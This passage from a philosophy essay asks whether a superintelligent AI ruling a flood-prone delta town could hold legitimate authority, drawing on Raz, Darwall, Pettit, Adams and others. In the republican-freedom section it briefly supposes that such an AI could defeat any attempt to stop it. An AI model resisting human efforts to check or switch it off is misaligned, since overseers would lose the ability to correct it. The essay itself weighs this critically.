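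The range of options people have depends on their surroundings. Davradou and Wood argue that Raz's theory therefore justifies protecting the environment in general. Their argument applies to the delta, since moving the town uphill would end a way of life that depends on the water. But an adequate range doesn't have to include any particular option, and a young resident could train as a carpenter or a nurse. The boatbuilder has already built his life around an option the move would take away, and he is too old to have much use for other options.

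Coercion removes options by threatening people, while manipulation can leave a person's options intact and interfere with how he chooses among them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that Raz's account is deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have noticed. On a relational account, a person's autonomy depends on how others treat him as well as on what he can do. The boatbuilder loses an option if a flood destroys his workshop, but if police take it to force him to leave, he also becomes subject to someone else's will.

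Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so losing a bad option doesn't reduce its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong. If Raz was right, a superintelligent ruler could remove every option it knew to be bad without any loss to people's autonomy, and it would probably recognise far more bad options than people do. But a man who could no longer cheat his business partner would lose the chance to be honest when cheating would have profited him. That loss seems small in the case of fraud, but perhaps not in the case of unwise marriages or doomed businesses, through which many people find out what they care about.

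### A dose, a marriage and a constitution

A patient who takes a blood thinner risks a clot if the dose is too low and bleeding if it is too high, and the right dose differs from person to person. An AI that had her blood results would choose the dose better than she could, and probably better than her doctor. Working out the milligrams herself wouldn't make her life better, so the independence condition doesn't require her to make the decision herself. The dose is therefore about as good a case for the AI's authority as there could be.

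A drug might prevent a patient's seizures but make her hands shake. A lower dose would keep her hands steady but allow more seizures. If she is a violinist, how many seizures she should accept to keep playing depends on how she wants to live, even though the choice is expressed as a dose. Most legal systems let a competent adult refuse treatment even when refusing is unwise, which suggests that the decision to accept a risk to oneself is legally the patient's own. If her seizures might cause a road accident, other people's safety matters too, and the case for letting her decide whether to drive is much weaker.

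Marriage is the clearest case of a matter people should decide for themselves. Suppose the AI predicted so well which couples would be happy that the people it matched had better marriages than people who chose for themselves. The normal justification thesis would then support its authority over whom they marry. But a husband values his marriage partly because his wife chose him, and she wouldn't have chosen him if she had married him because she was ordered to. Under the independence condition, the AI therefore has no authority over her choice, even if she would choose badly.

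The case is harder if the AI knows that her fiancé is likely to kill her. If the condition depends only on the kind of matter being decided, she has no duty to obey an order to leave him, even though her life is at stake. If it requires weighing the stakes against the value of deciding for herself, the order might bind her. An adviser could avoid most of the difficulty by telling her what it knows, since hardly anyone would still marry someone likely to kill them, and the decision would remain hers.

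Other people have a stronger claim on a person's choice of career than on her choice of spouse. From December 1943, Britain chose about one in ten young conscripts by ballot to work in coal mines instead of the armed forces. Many of them hated it, but few people would deny that a country at war may direct someone's work for a few years. A ruler that planned everybody's career in peacetime would be harder to defend. But a small country with only one person capable of becoming a heart surgeon might have a serious claim on her.

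Reasons may also fail to settle which career is best. Raz used the example of choosing between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, and they may not be equally good either. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, but often a small raise doesn't settle the matter. Raz called such options incommensurable. Someone choosing between them can't do better by following the orders of a ruler with superior judgement, because neither choice would be a mistake.

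Once she has chosen, her choice gives her reasons that she didn't have before. After twenty years of playing the clarinet, she has students who rely on her and a style she wants to perfect. Raz thought that people partly create their own reasons in this way as they make their lives. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds him unclear about what kind of reason-giving this involves. It also uses his idea to argue that not every appeal to the past commits the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what one has already put into it. What somebody has already done may partly determine what would now count as a success for her. A superintelligence could learn these reasons once they existed, but it couldn't create them for her by making the choice itself.

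Not every society leaves such choices to individuals. In many places, parents have chosen their children's spouses, and some still do. Raz thought autonomy was essential to the well-being of people in modern societies, where work and marriage are organised around people choosing for themselves, but he didn't claim that every good life had been autonomous. This makes the protection for such choices less secure than it looks. If a superintelligent ruler assigned everybody's job for two generations, people in the town might stop seeing a career as something to choose. The ruler might then have authority over careers that it lacked at the start.

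The independence condition doesn't fit a constitution well, because no citizen decides on one by herself. In a country of 50 million people, she has at most one vote, so she loses hardly any personal control over the result if the AI writes the constitution. If it matters that people make this decision themselves, the value would have to belong either to the people as a whole, which was the subject of the dispute about collective self-rule, or to each citizen in some way that doesn't require her to be the one deciding.

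According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Anna Stilz thinks that people have an interest, which doesn't depend on casting the deciding vote, in living under institutions that reflect their judgements and priorities. If a country's institutions don't, its citizens may find much of their lives alien and no longer feel that they are directing them. Stilz asks whether the population affirms its membership of the political community and accepts the procedures and values that structure it. She doesn't require consent, and she doesn't think democracy is enough by itself. On her view, people who refuse to recognise the requirements of basic justice have no claim to have their priorities respected.

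People can come to affirm a constitution that somebody else wrote. American occupation officials drafted most of Japan's postwar constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the Japanese legislature adopted it with changes. It lasted more than seventy years without an amendment, although the Liberal Democratic Party has campaigned since the 1950s for a constitution written by the Japanese themselves. A constitution drafted by a superintelligence might win similar acceptance, particularly if citizens could change it later.

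The encyclopedia raises a doubt about Stilz's view. If it is reasonable to reject a set of institutions only when there is no good case for living under them, then her condition matters only when two sets are equally justified. A wise ruler's constitution would rarely have an equally justified alternative, so people's priorities would rarely limit its authority unless they counted even when they favoured an inferior constitution.

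### When reasonable orders add up

The matters so far have been considered one at a time, but people live under all of a ruler's directives at once. The AI might tell a resident what to eat, when to sleep, how to travel to work, how much to save and which evenings to keep free for exercise. Each order might be justified, since deciding when to go to bed isn't more important than being healthy. But after a few hundred such orders, he might be left to choose his spouse, his vote and almost nothing else. He would be a little like Raz's man in the pit, whose options are too limited for him to be autonomous.

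For example, suppose the AI could take over 100 of the resident's minor decisions and make him 1 point better off on each. He loses only 0.1 points by giving up any one of them while he keeps the other 99, so each order is worth following. But giving up all 100 could lose him far more than 10 points, because a person with few decisions left values each one more. If the total loss were 150 points, following every order would leave him 50 points worse off, even though each order was reasonable when considered alone.

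The independence condition doesn't show which orders should stop being binding. If the AI issues them one after another, the later ones might fail because earlier ones have already taken away too many of a person's choices. Whether he must go to bed at ten would then depend on whether the AI gave that order before or after an order about breakfast. If it issued them all on the same morning, there would be no obvious way to tell which had gone too far.

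One problem is that Raz didn't say how large a "matter" is. If bedtime is a matter, the AI may decide it, but "how to spend one's days" might be a matter too, and the independence condition might protect that. Raz's account of autonomy applies to a whole life, so by that account something would have gone wrong if the AI decided every small matter. A defender of the service conception could therefore require a ruler's directives, taken together, to leave its subjects an adequate range of options. This seems reasonable, though it would leave the resident unsure which orders he could ignore.

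Human governments rarely reach this point, because they know too little about people's daily lives and know less than their subjects about many matters. A superintelligence would have neither limit, so its subjects could sensibly give up one small decision after another without noticing how few they had left.

### Who decides where the line falls

The service conception also needs an account of who decides whether a matter belongs to the subject or to the ruler. Raz distinguished an authority's mistakes about its jurisdiction from its other mistakes. If the arbitrator between the two neighbours misjudges the effect of the ivy, his ruling still binds them. If he also orders them to repaint their front doors, that part of the ruling is void, because they never asked him about doors. People can ordinarily recognise a mistake about jurisdiction without repeating the arbitrator's work.

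If a ruler has authority over everything it judges better than its subjects, except what they ought to decide for themselves, the limits of its authority are not obvious. When the AI orders the boatbuilder to leave, he may reply that where he lives is his own business. The AI may answer that it isn't, because rescue crews would have to come for him. Who is right depends on how important it is for him to choose his home and how much danger he would cause by staying, and the AI judges questions like these better than he does.

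The normal justification thesis therefore seems to give the AI authority over the boundary of its own authority. The boatbuilder would respect the real boundary better by accepting the AI's view of it than by relying on his own, which is obviously biased towards staying. The independence condition can block this only if it is more important for people to decide for themselves which decisions are theirs than to get the boundary right. But the AI could also judge better whether that is more important, so the same argument applies again.

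Raz's theory gives a formal answer, because a ruler doesn't gain authority by believing that it has it. If the AI wrongly claimed the right to choose people's spouses, its orders would be void, however sincere the claim. But somebody has to recognise that they are void. If the residents must defer to the AI on that question, they will obey the void orders, and if they rely on their own judgement, they will sometimes refuse orders that do bind them.

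Hershovitz pressed the objection that Raz's test would give authority to an expert dictator. Tucker thinks this objection is strong, but that critics weaken it by aiming it at the normal justification thesis instead of at the separate limits Raz placed on jurisdiction. This is easier to see with a superintelligent ruler, which passes the normal justification thesis almost everywhere. Only those limits could stop it from becoming an expert dictator, and Raz left them vague.

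Human constitutions have this problem too. A supreme court decides how far its own powers extend, though nobody thinks its judges are infallible. Other people can usually amend the constitution, appoint new judges or refuse to enforce a ruling that goes too far. Similarly, a human institution could decide which matters the AI may rule on, and the AI would have to accept its decisions. The institution would make more mistakes than the AI, and people would sometimes suffer for them. Anyone who favours this arrangement must either think it is worth having despite these mistakes or doubt that the AI is as good as it seems.

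### A friendly master

A further objection is that people would depend on the ruler's goodwill even if it always left them to decide what they should decide for themselves. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying that once computers had control, people might survive only if the computers allowed it, and that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Many writers on AI have responded by asking how to make such machines friendly, so that they would go on caring about human interests. But a friendly machine would still have power over people, as a kind owner has over a pet.

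The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what is wrong with that position. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if somebody else dominates him, meaning that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices he is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever interferes to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. The slave of a gentle master may do whatever he likes for years, but he is still unfree, because his master could stop him tomorrow. Citizens of a good republic obey laws without being dominated, because they can challenge the laws and, in the end, remove the government.

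Suppose that the delta's AI lets residents choose their own spouses and careers. They can do so only because it permits them. Its defenders may say that it would interfere only when that served people's interests, so its power isn't arbitrary. A republican would answer that only its good intentions keep it within those limits. If the residents thought it had gone wrong, they could complain, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it. Like employees with a powerful manager, they would also have a motive to please it, and might plan their lives around what it could do to them.

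The AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to act against people's interests. This would be much better than relying on luck, and it would make it harder to say that the AI dominates people, because it is unclear in what sense the AI could do something it will never want to do. A republican may insist that the residents are still unfree if only the AI's own wishes protect them. It might help if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests, but nobody knows whether engineers could build that into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests was wrong, or became wrong as people changed.

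Critics of Pettit have argued that his standard is too demanding. A large enough group of neighbours could overpower anyone, so if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, nobody has ever been free. A republican can reply that the neighbours would first have to organise, and that laws and other people would stand in their way. This reply is much weaker for a superintelligence, which could act alone and would face no comparable opposition.

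The objection is to the AI's power, whether it rules or only advises. An adviser that could take over the town whenever it liked would dominate the residents without giving them orders, while a ruler that passed Raz's test but ran on a computer the town could switch off would not dominate them. Domination by itself also doesn't cancel a duty to obey. If the AI already has irresistible power, the boatbuilder doesn't become any freer by staying on the delta, and the order to leave may still serve his other reasons. The argument is much stronger when people are deciding whether to build such a machine or give it control. It then gives them a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on doubting the machine's wisdom or kindness.

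A defender of the service conception can answer that a wise ruler would leave people room to choose. It would understand why they need to choose their own friends, make enough small decisions themselves and live under institutions they recognise as their own. Under the independence condition, its orders would have no authority on matters people should decide for themselves, and a ruler that cared about ruling legitimately wouldn't give such orders. This is a good answer to the fear that a superintelligence would manage every detail of people's lives. But a republican would object that people would still have this freedom only because the ruler allowed it.

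The AI might also give up the power to interfere in certain matters. It could, for instance, hand the town control over the marriage courts and destroy its own means of overriding them. If it couldn't reverse this, residents would no longer depend on its goodwill in those matters. But it would also be unable to step in if the town used its freedom to do something terrible, such as letting parents marry off twelve-year-olds. A ruler that wanted people to be free would have to decide beforehand how much of that risk to accept on their behalf.

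## 2006 onwards: whether a ruler must answer to those it commands

Raz's independence condition limits the matters on which a ruler may give orders. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall thought that even on the remaining matters, nobody has the right to give orders unless both sides can make demands on each other and hold each other to account. If he was right, the AI on the delta could be correct about the river and leave people's marriages alone, and still have no right to command the boatbuilder.

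### Making demands

Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. He has a reason to move because it hurts her, and anybody could point that out to him. But she can also demand that he move, because the foot is hers. Darwall used a case like this to introduce second-personal reasons, which exist only because one person may validly demand something of another and hold them to account for it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), Darwall claims that moral obligation, responsibility, rights and the dignity of persons all involve such reasons. A review of his main book, *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), gives the example of someone who has received ten guns in return for a promise of ten pounds of butter. He may have good reasons to hand over the butter, but on Darwall's view his obligation consists in the other party's authority to demand it.

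People can hold someone to account by blaming or resenting them, without punishing them, and they hold themselves to account when they feel guilty. The passenger has a special standing to complain about what the man did to her foot, but everyone else on the ferry may blame him too, as fellow members of the moral community.

Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, explain that for Darwall four ideas imply one another: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, the reason that the demand creates, and accountability for complying with it. Nobody can derive any of them from facts that don't already include one. On this view, facts about who knows most, or who would gain by listening to whom, can never by themselves establish a right to command.

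Darwall applied this even to God. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf had argued that moral obligations come from God's commands, but that God can oblige only beings who are able to accept his authority and blame themselves for disobeying, rather than merely fear punishment. Darwall replied that beings who can do this can already make demands on themselves from a standpoint that all rational agents share, so God could not be the only one with authority. A superintelligence would have a much weaker claim than God to be exempt from answering to those it commands.

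### The wrong kind of reason

Darwall thought that Raz had confused reasons to treat orders as binding with reasons why they are binding. The boatbuilder might do better if he treated the AI's orders as binding. That gives him a reason to treat them that way, and perhaps to train himself to, but Darwall denied that it makes them binding. Similarly, if an eccentric offers someone a million pounds to believe that the moon is hollow, she has a reason to want the belief but no reason to think it true. Darwall took the general point from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who had argued that the usefulness of holding people responsible is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that they are responsible. Likewise, even if protecting certain rights would do a great deal of good, that would not show that anyone has them.

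In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall agrees with Raz that authorities give people reasons that replace some of their own, but he thinks they can do so only because people are accountable for complying. One of his examples, which Star and Delmas discuss, is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do best to treat the recording as a binding order. But the clock has no standing to give orders or to blame him for going back to sleep, and Darwall thinks the same would be true of a person the owner hired to say the same thing. He grants that Raz's test looks plausible in some cases, but thinks that in those cases people are already accountable to one another. Drivers, for instance, owe each other care before anyone writes a highway code.

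Raz could answer that his thesis is about what makes orders binding, and that he never inferred that an order is binding from the usefulness of treating it as binding. If the thesis is true, helping people act on their reasons is the right kind of reason for authority. Star and Delmas point out that many moral philosophers, especially consequentialists, would accept Darwall's charge only if they already shared much of his outlook. Darwall therefore also needed cases that people would judge the same way whatever theory they held.

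### The financial expert

In 2010, Darwall imagined having purely self-interested reasons to save for his retirement. He would save better if he followed a financial expert's directives, and the value of making his own choices did not outweigh this benefit. Taking her advice would not do as well, so he would have to treat her as entitled to order him to invest, not just to advise it. His situation therefore seems to pass Raz's test. Yet it would be odd for her to accuse him of disobedience if he imprudently spent the money on a yacht.

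Estlund had made a similar point by distinguishing experts from bosses, but Darwall's case has the advantage of working from Raz's own premises. Raz wrote that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey, and the expert doesn't seem able to invoke one.

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she passes his test. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes the reply and reconstructs the principles behind it. The expert's opinion gives Darwall good reason to believe that if he is to buy into a pension fund, he should choose the one she names. If he does believe it, Raz wrote, "She does not know what he should do better than he does." Her advantage was her knowledge, which he now shares because she has told him which fund to choose.

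According to McBride, the reply depends on two principles. The first is that a person fails the test on a particular matter if, once she has given her instruction, the subject knows as well as she does what to do about it. The second is that she can have authority only if the subject is able to know that she knows better. But a subject who can tell that the expert knows better can adopt her conclusion on her word alone, and then he knows as well as she does what to do. This happens with each instruction, so she never acquires authority over his investments in general.

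The principle about equal knowledge seems to rule out authority that Raz accepted. When a legislature tells drivers to keep left, every driver knows which side to use as well as the legislature does, yet Raz thought that traffic law could bind. McBride assumes that the traffic case escapes the principle but doesn't explain why. The explanation is probably that Raz's own wording is narrower. He said that an instruction fails the test when the only reason to think it correct is that it expresses an expert's view, and the expert would hold that view whether or not she gave the instruction. The pension fund was the best one before the expert mentioned it, but drivers had no reason to keep left until the legislature chose that side and they could expect one another to use it. Raz also mentioned cases in which an authority fixes a vague boundary, as when a council decides how loud a party may be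 after midnight.

On this reply, the order has two parts, the instruction to leave the delta and the deadline for leaving. The AI thinks the delta is too dangerous to live on, and would think so even if it had never ordered anyone out. Once the boatbuilder believes this, he knows as well as the AI does that he should go, so the AI no longer passes Raz's test on whether he should leave. The deadline is different, because the date was open until the AI picked one. The AI could therefore have authority over when the residents leave without having authority over whether they do.

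Raz can defend his thesis against Darwall's example in this way, but the thesis then doesn't support the four steps, which move from the AI's better judgement to a duty to obey it. On Raz's reply, better judgement alone gives people only a reason to believe the AI. The AI would have authority only where its orders settled something that its knowledge had left open.

The reply is also less convincing if Darwall believes the expert but puts off acting on her advice. Suppose his pension would be worth 60 if he chose alone, 85 if he took her advice but delayed, and 95 if he treated her instructions as orders. Once she has advised him, he knows as well as she does which fund to buy, but he would still do better by obeying. Raz's test compares how well people conform to their reasons, not how much they know, so she passes it as worded. It still seems wrong to say that she may order him about.

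According to McBride, Raz repeated in 2010 that passing the test doesn't guarantee authority, so Darwall's case doesn't refute the thesis as Raz understood it. But step 1 of the argument for the AI treats passing the test as sufficient for authority, and the dithering saver is a good counterexample to that.

Star and Delmas would rather accept that the expert has authority. They imagine a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and they think the coach's order to get up at seven binds him. They think people doubt this because one adult rarely knows what is best for another. They would not find it strange to call a teacher an authority over her student if she knew completely what was best for him and he had good grounds to believe that she did. They even suggest that an alarm clock might be an authority.

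A superintelligence might have the complete knowledge that they imagine, so their view is the most favourable to the AI. But they describe a weak kind of authority, in which the student ought to follow the teacher whether or not anyone could blame him for refusing. At the public meeting, the boatbuilder had already admitted that staying was probably foolish. If the AI has only this kind of authority, he can accept it and still deny that he is doing anything wrong.

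The man also chose to hire the coach, and a supporter of Darwall could say that this agreement gives the coach his authority. Star and Delmas compare the coach with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about someone and turns up with an instruction that could change his life. Most people would feel free to ignore the stranger, which Star and Delmas explain by the lack of well-grounded trust, not the lack of a contract. The choice between these explanations matters for the delta, where the residents have good grounds to trust the AI after thirty years of accurate warnings but never hired it. How much agreement matters is still an open question even for ordinary bosses. Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, uses employment as his test case for the consent theory of authority.

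### From being cleverer to being in charge

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, argues that Raz's test might show either that a person is justified in accepting someone else's orders as binding or that the other person has a right to rule him, and that the first doesn't imply the second. For example, a man may be justified in deciding to do whatever his sister tells him about money, even if she had no right to his obedience beforehand.

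Himma doubts that the test normally justifies even the resolution. If a patient can get the benefits of her doctor's advice by giving it great weight, she has no need to give up her own judgement as well. But he allows that a person might be justified in treating someone's orders as binding if she knew that the other person was infallible about her interests and always sincere, or if she knew that she was hopeless at judging her interests herself. A superintelligent ruler would come close to the first case, and most people would come close to the second compared with it. So this part of Himma's argument weakens as the machine improves, though his distinction between accepting a ruler and being subject to its right to rule does not.

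Himma also argues that nobody can have a moral obligation to accept an authority if accepting it means adopting an attitude, because morality governs conduct. A father can have a duty to look after his child but not a duty to feel love. Raz would have agreed that the law requires people only to act as it says. A duty just to do what the AI orders avoids this problem, but if the order is for the boatbuilder's own good, it is hard to say whom he would wrong by refusing. Himma finds it unnatural to say that people owe themselves moral obligations, except perhaps not to do themselves grave harm. That exception might cover a man who stays to drown, but it wouldn't cover someone who ignores the AI's instructions about his pension.

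Hershovitz, who had defended citizens' right to a say in 2003, made a different argument in *The Role of Authority* (2011). He thought philosophers should look at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, and ask whether the practices that contain those roles are justified. He denied that authority has a single characteristic function, and that being able to perform a function is enough to give someone authority.

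In Lit Hub's *Parenting 101*, an excerpt from a later book, Hershovitz describes his struggles to get his small son Rex to put on his shoes. As a parent, he can also give Rex new responsibilities. Washing the dishes isn't Rex's job until Hershovitz tells him to do it, and only then may Hershovitz be angry if Rex leaves them in the sink. A neighbour with better views on hygiene could tell Rex the same thing without making it his job.

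The delta's AI has been a forecaster for thirty years. To be a ruler, it would need a practice that included that role, with a way of appointing a ruler and an account of what the ruler could decide and what it owed people in return. The AI's wisdom would be a strong argument for creating the role and giving it to the AI, but wisdom alone would not make it a ruler. A defender of Raz might reply that his test then applies to the whole practice, since people may do better with such a ruler than without one. That reply is fair, but it gives up the idea that the AI has a right to be obeyed simply because it is wiser.

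### What a commander takes on

Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, keeps Raz's test but makes it only one of four conditions. He begins with a person who gives another an order. She demands that the other person act because she says so, which puts her above him and exposes him to her mistakes. By making this demand, she implies that it is appropriate, and so takes responsibility for what follows. A stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop is right about smoking, but the smoker will probably question whether the stranger is entitled to give the order.

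Adams illustrates the conditions with two friends who are hiking far from help when they come across badly injured people. One friend is a doctor. The other already has a duty to help, and he will fulfil it better by doing what she tells him than by using his own judgement. She accepts the responsibility of giving him orders, and she is trustworthy enough, given what he risks by following them. Adams concludes that she has authority over him until the emergency is over. If she were mainly interested in studying hiking injuries, she would fail the trustworthiness condition, however skilled she was, and he should check what she said instead of deferring to it.

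The requirement that the subject already have a duty rules out the financial expert's authority, because nobody has a duty to get the best possible pension. Adams thinks it also avoids critics' objection that Raz's theory subjects people to trainers, cooking instructors and "reliable computers". The requirement would exclude most of the orders a superintelligent ruler might give about diet, sleep and savings. But consent can create a duty, so the AI could still direct the diet of a resident who had promised to follow its instructions.

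The boatbuilder has a duty not to make rescue crews risk their lives for him without good reason, and if his grandchildren lived with him, he would have a duty to keep them safe. The AI judges better than he does what those duties require, so on Adams's account it might bind him to be away when the river rises, if it also met the remaining conditions. It would be much harder for it to bind him to leave for his own sake, because he has no duty to live as long as he can.

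### Whether an AI could answer for its orders

Adams requires a commander to understand what giving orders involves and to accept responsibility for it. If she doesn't meet this condition, people may still have good reason to do as she says, but she can't demand that they do. Similarly, a factory owner may have to follow a rule about storing chemicals because it is a good guide to safe storage. A tide table fails Adams's condition, and it is unclear whether any AI could meet it.

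*The Death of the Legal Author* argues that large language models produce legal texts without intending anything. In November 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that the council had passed an ordinance written entirely by ChatGPT. He had used a 49-word prompt and kept this secret until after the vote. In Massachusetts, state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating such systems, and included a clause attributing any errors to the human authors, not the language model.

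The paper concludes that people can make law without an intending author behind the text. That may well be right about law, since customs can be part of a legal system even though nobody intended most of them. But the Brazilian ordinance that ChatGPT wrote became law on the authority of the 35 councillors who adopted it, whom voters could blame and replace. Finegold's clause assigned responsibility in the same way. These cases show that an AI can write a binding order, but not that anyone could owe obedience to an AI.

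*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes the common objection that rule by algorithms, or algocracy, is illegitimate because nobody can see how the algorithms reach their decisions. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. An official who refuses to explain why she has stopped someone's pension might violate such an obligation. Algorithms, however, don't seem to be under these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to them with somewhat less force. The paper concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

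Darwall's account supplies one of the new arguments that the paper calls for. If an algorithm can't owe its subjects anything, it can't be a party to the kind of relationship in which one side may command the other. A superintelligent ruler without duties couldn't be blamed for failing in them, but for the same reason it would have no authority. A flood also has no duties to the people it drowns, and nobody thinks this gives it any rights over them. The people who installed the ruler and left it running would still have all their usual obligations, and the public could complain to them.

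Something that isn't a person may still be able to answer for its actions, as a flood cannot. Companies pay compensation, correct their mistakes and answer in court, although few people think that a company feels guilty. Adams thinks that an institution can be committed to acting for the right reasons through its rules, such as a bill of rights, and can accept responsibility by publishing its reasons and submitting to checks. He also thinks that officials receive their authority from the institution as a whole, so an individual bureaucrat doesn't have to be trustworthy.

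An AI could hold delegated authority in this way. If the delta's town council issued the order to leave on the AI's recommendation and took responsibility for it, the residents would know whom to hold to account. The arrangement would be sound as long as the council could question the AI and sometimes reject its recommendations. If the councillors signed whatever it produced because none of them could judge it, they would be answering for decisions they didn't control.

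### Whom the boatbuilder would wrong

A driver who runs a red light breaks a duty he owes to other road users, and perhaps to the state that put the light there, but not to the light itself. Adams accepts the general point, holding that a commander may be entitled to demand obedience even though people don't owe it to her in particular.

The boatbuilder could likewise owe it to other people to leave. If rescue crews will have to come for him, he owes it to them. If his neighbours have given up their homes on the understanding that everyone would go, he may owe it to them in fairness, as the tenth skipper did in the bay. If the town council adopted the order by a fair vote, he may owe it to his fellow citizens to respect the result. In each case the AI's order affects what he must do, but by ignoring it he would wrong these people and not the AI. The AI could then have something like the power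 to impose duties without the full right to rule, which includes a claim to be obeyed.

Darwall would object that someone who can't hold people to account can't impose duties on them. Raz rejected this connection. Star and Delmas report that he thought Darwall was concerned with who may demand that people do their existing duties, whereas his own subject was the power to give them new ones. Within a government, different bodies can hold these two powers, since a legislature makes the law on theft and leaves police and judges to deal with thieves. Darwall could reply that legislature, police and judges all act for the same state, which does hold thieves to account. On that view, an AI could make rules as part of such a state, but its authority would come from the state and would end if the state withdrew its backing.

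Raz also denied that the two theories were in competition. He allowed that his own might need an account of second-personal reasons to complete it, though he didn't think adding one would improve it. The disagreement may seldom matter in practice for human rulers, since they can nearly always be parties to both kinds of relationship. But for an AI, it determines whether a machine that can't be blamed could be a ruler at all.

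### If the AI were a moral agent

If a future AI were a full moral agent, it could understand a complaint, see that it was justified and change its conduct for that reason. The boatbuilder could blame it for a careless order and expect an apology, and the AI could resent being lied to. Darwall's objection to the alarm clock would no longer apply, and it would make sense to say that the residents owed the AI something.

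However, Darwall attributed the same basic authority to every free and rational agent, so the AI would join the moral community as an equal. It could demand that people keep their promises to it, and perhaps that they not destroy it without good reason. It would have no authority to order them to move house just because it was cleverer. Being a moral agent would make it eligible for that kind of authority, but it would still need an office that people had reason to recognise, a promise of obedience or an emergency like the one on the hike.

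The AI would also have to remain the same agent for long enough to answer for what it did. If its engineers retrained it after a disastrous evacuation, the residents might end up blaming a system with different values that had never given the order. Governments solve a similar problem when ministers change by making the office responsible. An office could answer for an AI's orders too, but then the institution would again be answering instead of the AI.

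The AI would be far more powerful than its subjects, but they would still have standing to make demands of it. A prisoner can validly demand that his guards stop beating him even though he can't make them stop, and Star and Delmas note that Darwall thought power irrelevant to whether someone has a valid claim. The weaker side also usually has some power. Hershovitz could pick Rex up and force his shoes on, but Rex could lie on the floor and go limp. Four thousand residents sitting in the road would give most governments serious trouble, but they might have less effect on a superintelligence, which could foresee the protest weeks earlier and reroute the buses.

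The difference in understanding may be a worse problem than the difference in power. To blame the AI, the residents would have to distinguish a culpable mistake from a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If a flood wall collapsed after the AI had moved the wall's repair budget to the hospital, they might have to ask the AI whether it had been negligent. A conscientious AI would tell them the truth, but it would notice nearly every time they disobeyed it, while they would notice very few of its failures. It would therefore hold them to account far more often than they held it to account.

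Darwall's theory doesn't rule out authority on these terms, because it requires only that subjects be entitled to demand an answer, even if they can't force the ruler to give one. Adams's account is stricter. The more people risk by deferring, the more trustworthy he requires the authority to be, and a ruler with authority over nearly everything would expose them to about as much risk as any ruler could. A very good character might be enough, but for institutions Adams relies on constitutions, separated powers and public justification. On his account, the residents of the delta might therefore have a duty to obey a less able AI whose orders a court could annul, but no duty to obey a wiser one restrained only by its conscience.

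## 2012 onwards: replacing one's own judgement or weighing it

Even if the AI on the delta has no right to command anyone, the residents still have to decide what to believe when it contradicts them. Suppose the boatbuilder thinks his street will stay dry and the AI forecasts two metres of water. He could replace his opinion with the AI's, or he could give the AI's opinion far more weight than his own and reach a conclusion from both. Raz's pre-emption thesis requires the first, because it holds that a directive replaces some of the subject's own reasons. If weighing works equally well, people could have the full benefit of the AI's wisdom and still judge every order for themselves.

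### From action to belief

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) summarises how her 2012 book extended Raz's theory from action to belief. She starts from people's trust in their own minds. Nobody can show that their faculties are reliable without using them, so everybody has to trust their own faculties to some extent. Other people have the same kind of faculties, so consistency requires some trust in theirs too. A person who thinks carefully will then notice that certain people are more likely than she is to reach the truth on some subjects.

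Zagzebski holds that when a person believes an authority, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons on the question, not simply join them. One test of who counts as an authority follows Raz closely. The person must conscientiously judge that she is more likely to believe truths and avoid falsehoods by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. Under Zagzebski's alternative test, she must judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own later reflection than one she works out herself. This second test would be risky with a superintelligence, because if the AI supplies most of the news and arguments that a resident will ever reflect on, almost any belief it gives her may survive.

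Zagzebski extends her account to morality. She thinks people can reasonably take a moral belief on authority, although they can't gain moral understanding that way. A resident could therefore reasonably believe the AI when it says that the town ought to move, without understanding why.

Zagzebski (2023), in *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme*, the Hungarian translation of a 2016 essay on religious authority, adds two cautions. First, an authority's advantage may be so slight that someone who has already formed a view can't be sure it exists, and deferring may then be unwise. Second, it can be reasonable to suspend judgement when authorities contradict one another. The first caution would not apply to a superintelligence on most subjects. The second would still apply if the town consulted two superintelligences that disagreed.

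Zagzebski writes about what a rational person should believe and avoids the word "duty". The philosopher Arnon Keren goes further and holds that an authority can make it someone's duty to believe her. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what positive duties towards experts could remain for someone who rejects the pre-emption thesis. Even Keren's stronger view would leave the boatbuilder's question open, because the boatbuilder already believes the AI and doubts only that its order binds him.

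### Believing a source and obeying it

McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, agrees with Zagzebski that authority over belief exists, but doubts that her account describes it. Suppose a man copies his neighbour's gardening methods because she gardens better than he does. He isn't obeying her, since she hasn't told him to do anything. She doesn't hold her beliefs about roses in order to give him reasons, whereas someone who gives an order does so to change what another person has reason to do.

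McMyler also doubts that one reason for belief can exclude another in the way Raz described. Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons not to act on certain considerations, and refraining from acting on them is itself something a person can do. Ann, who was too tired to judge an investment, could decide not to act on her impressions of it. But a reason for belief bears on whether something is true, and facts about the investment can't settle the different question of whether to believe something on a particular ground.

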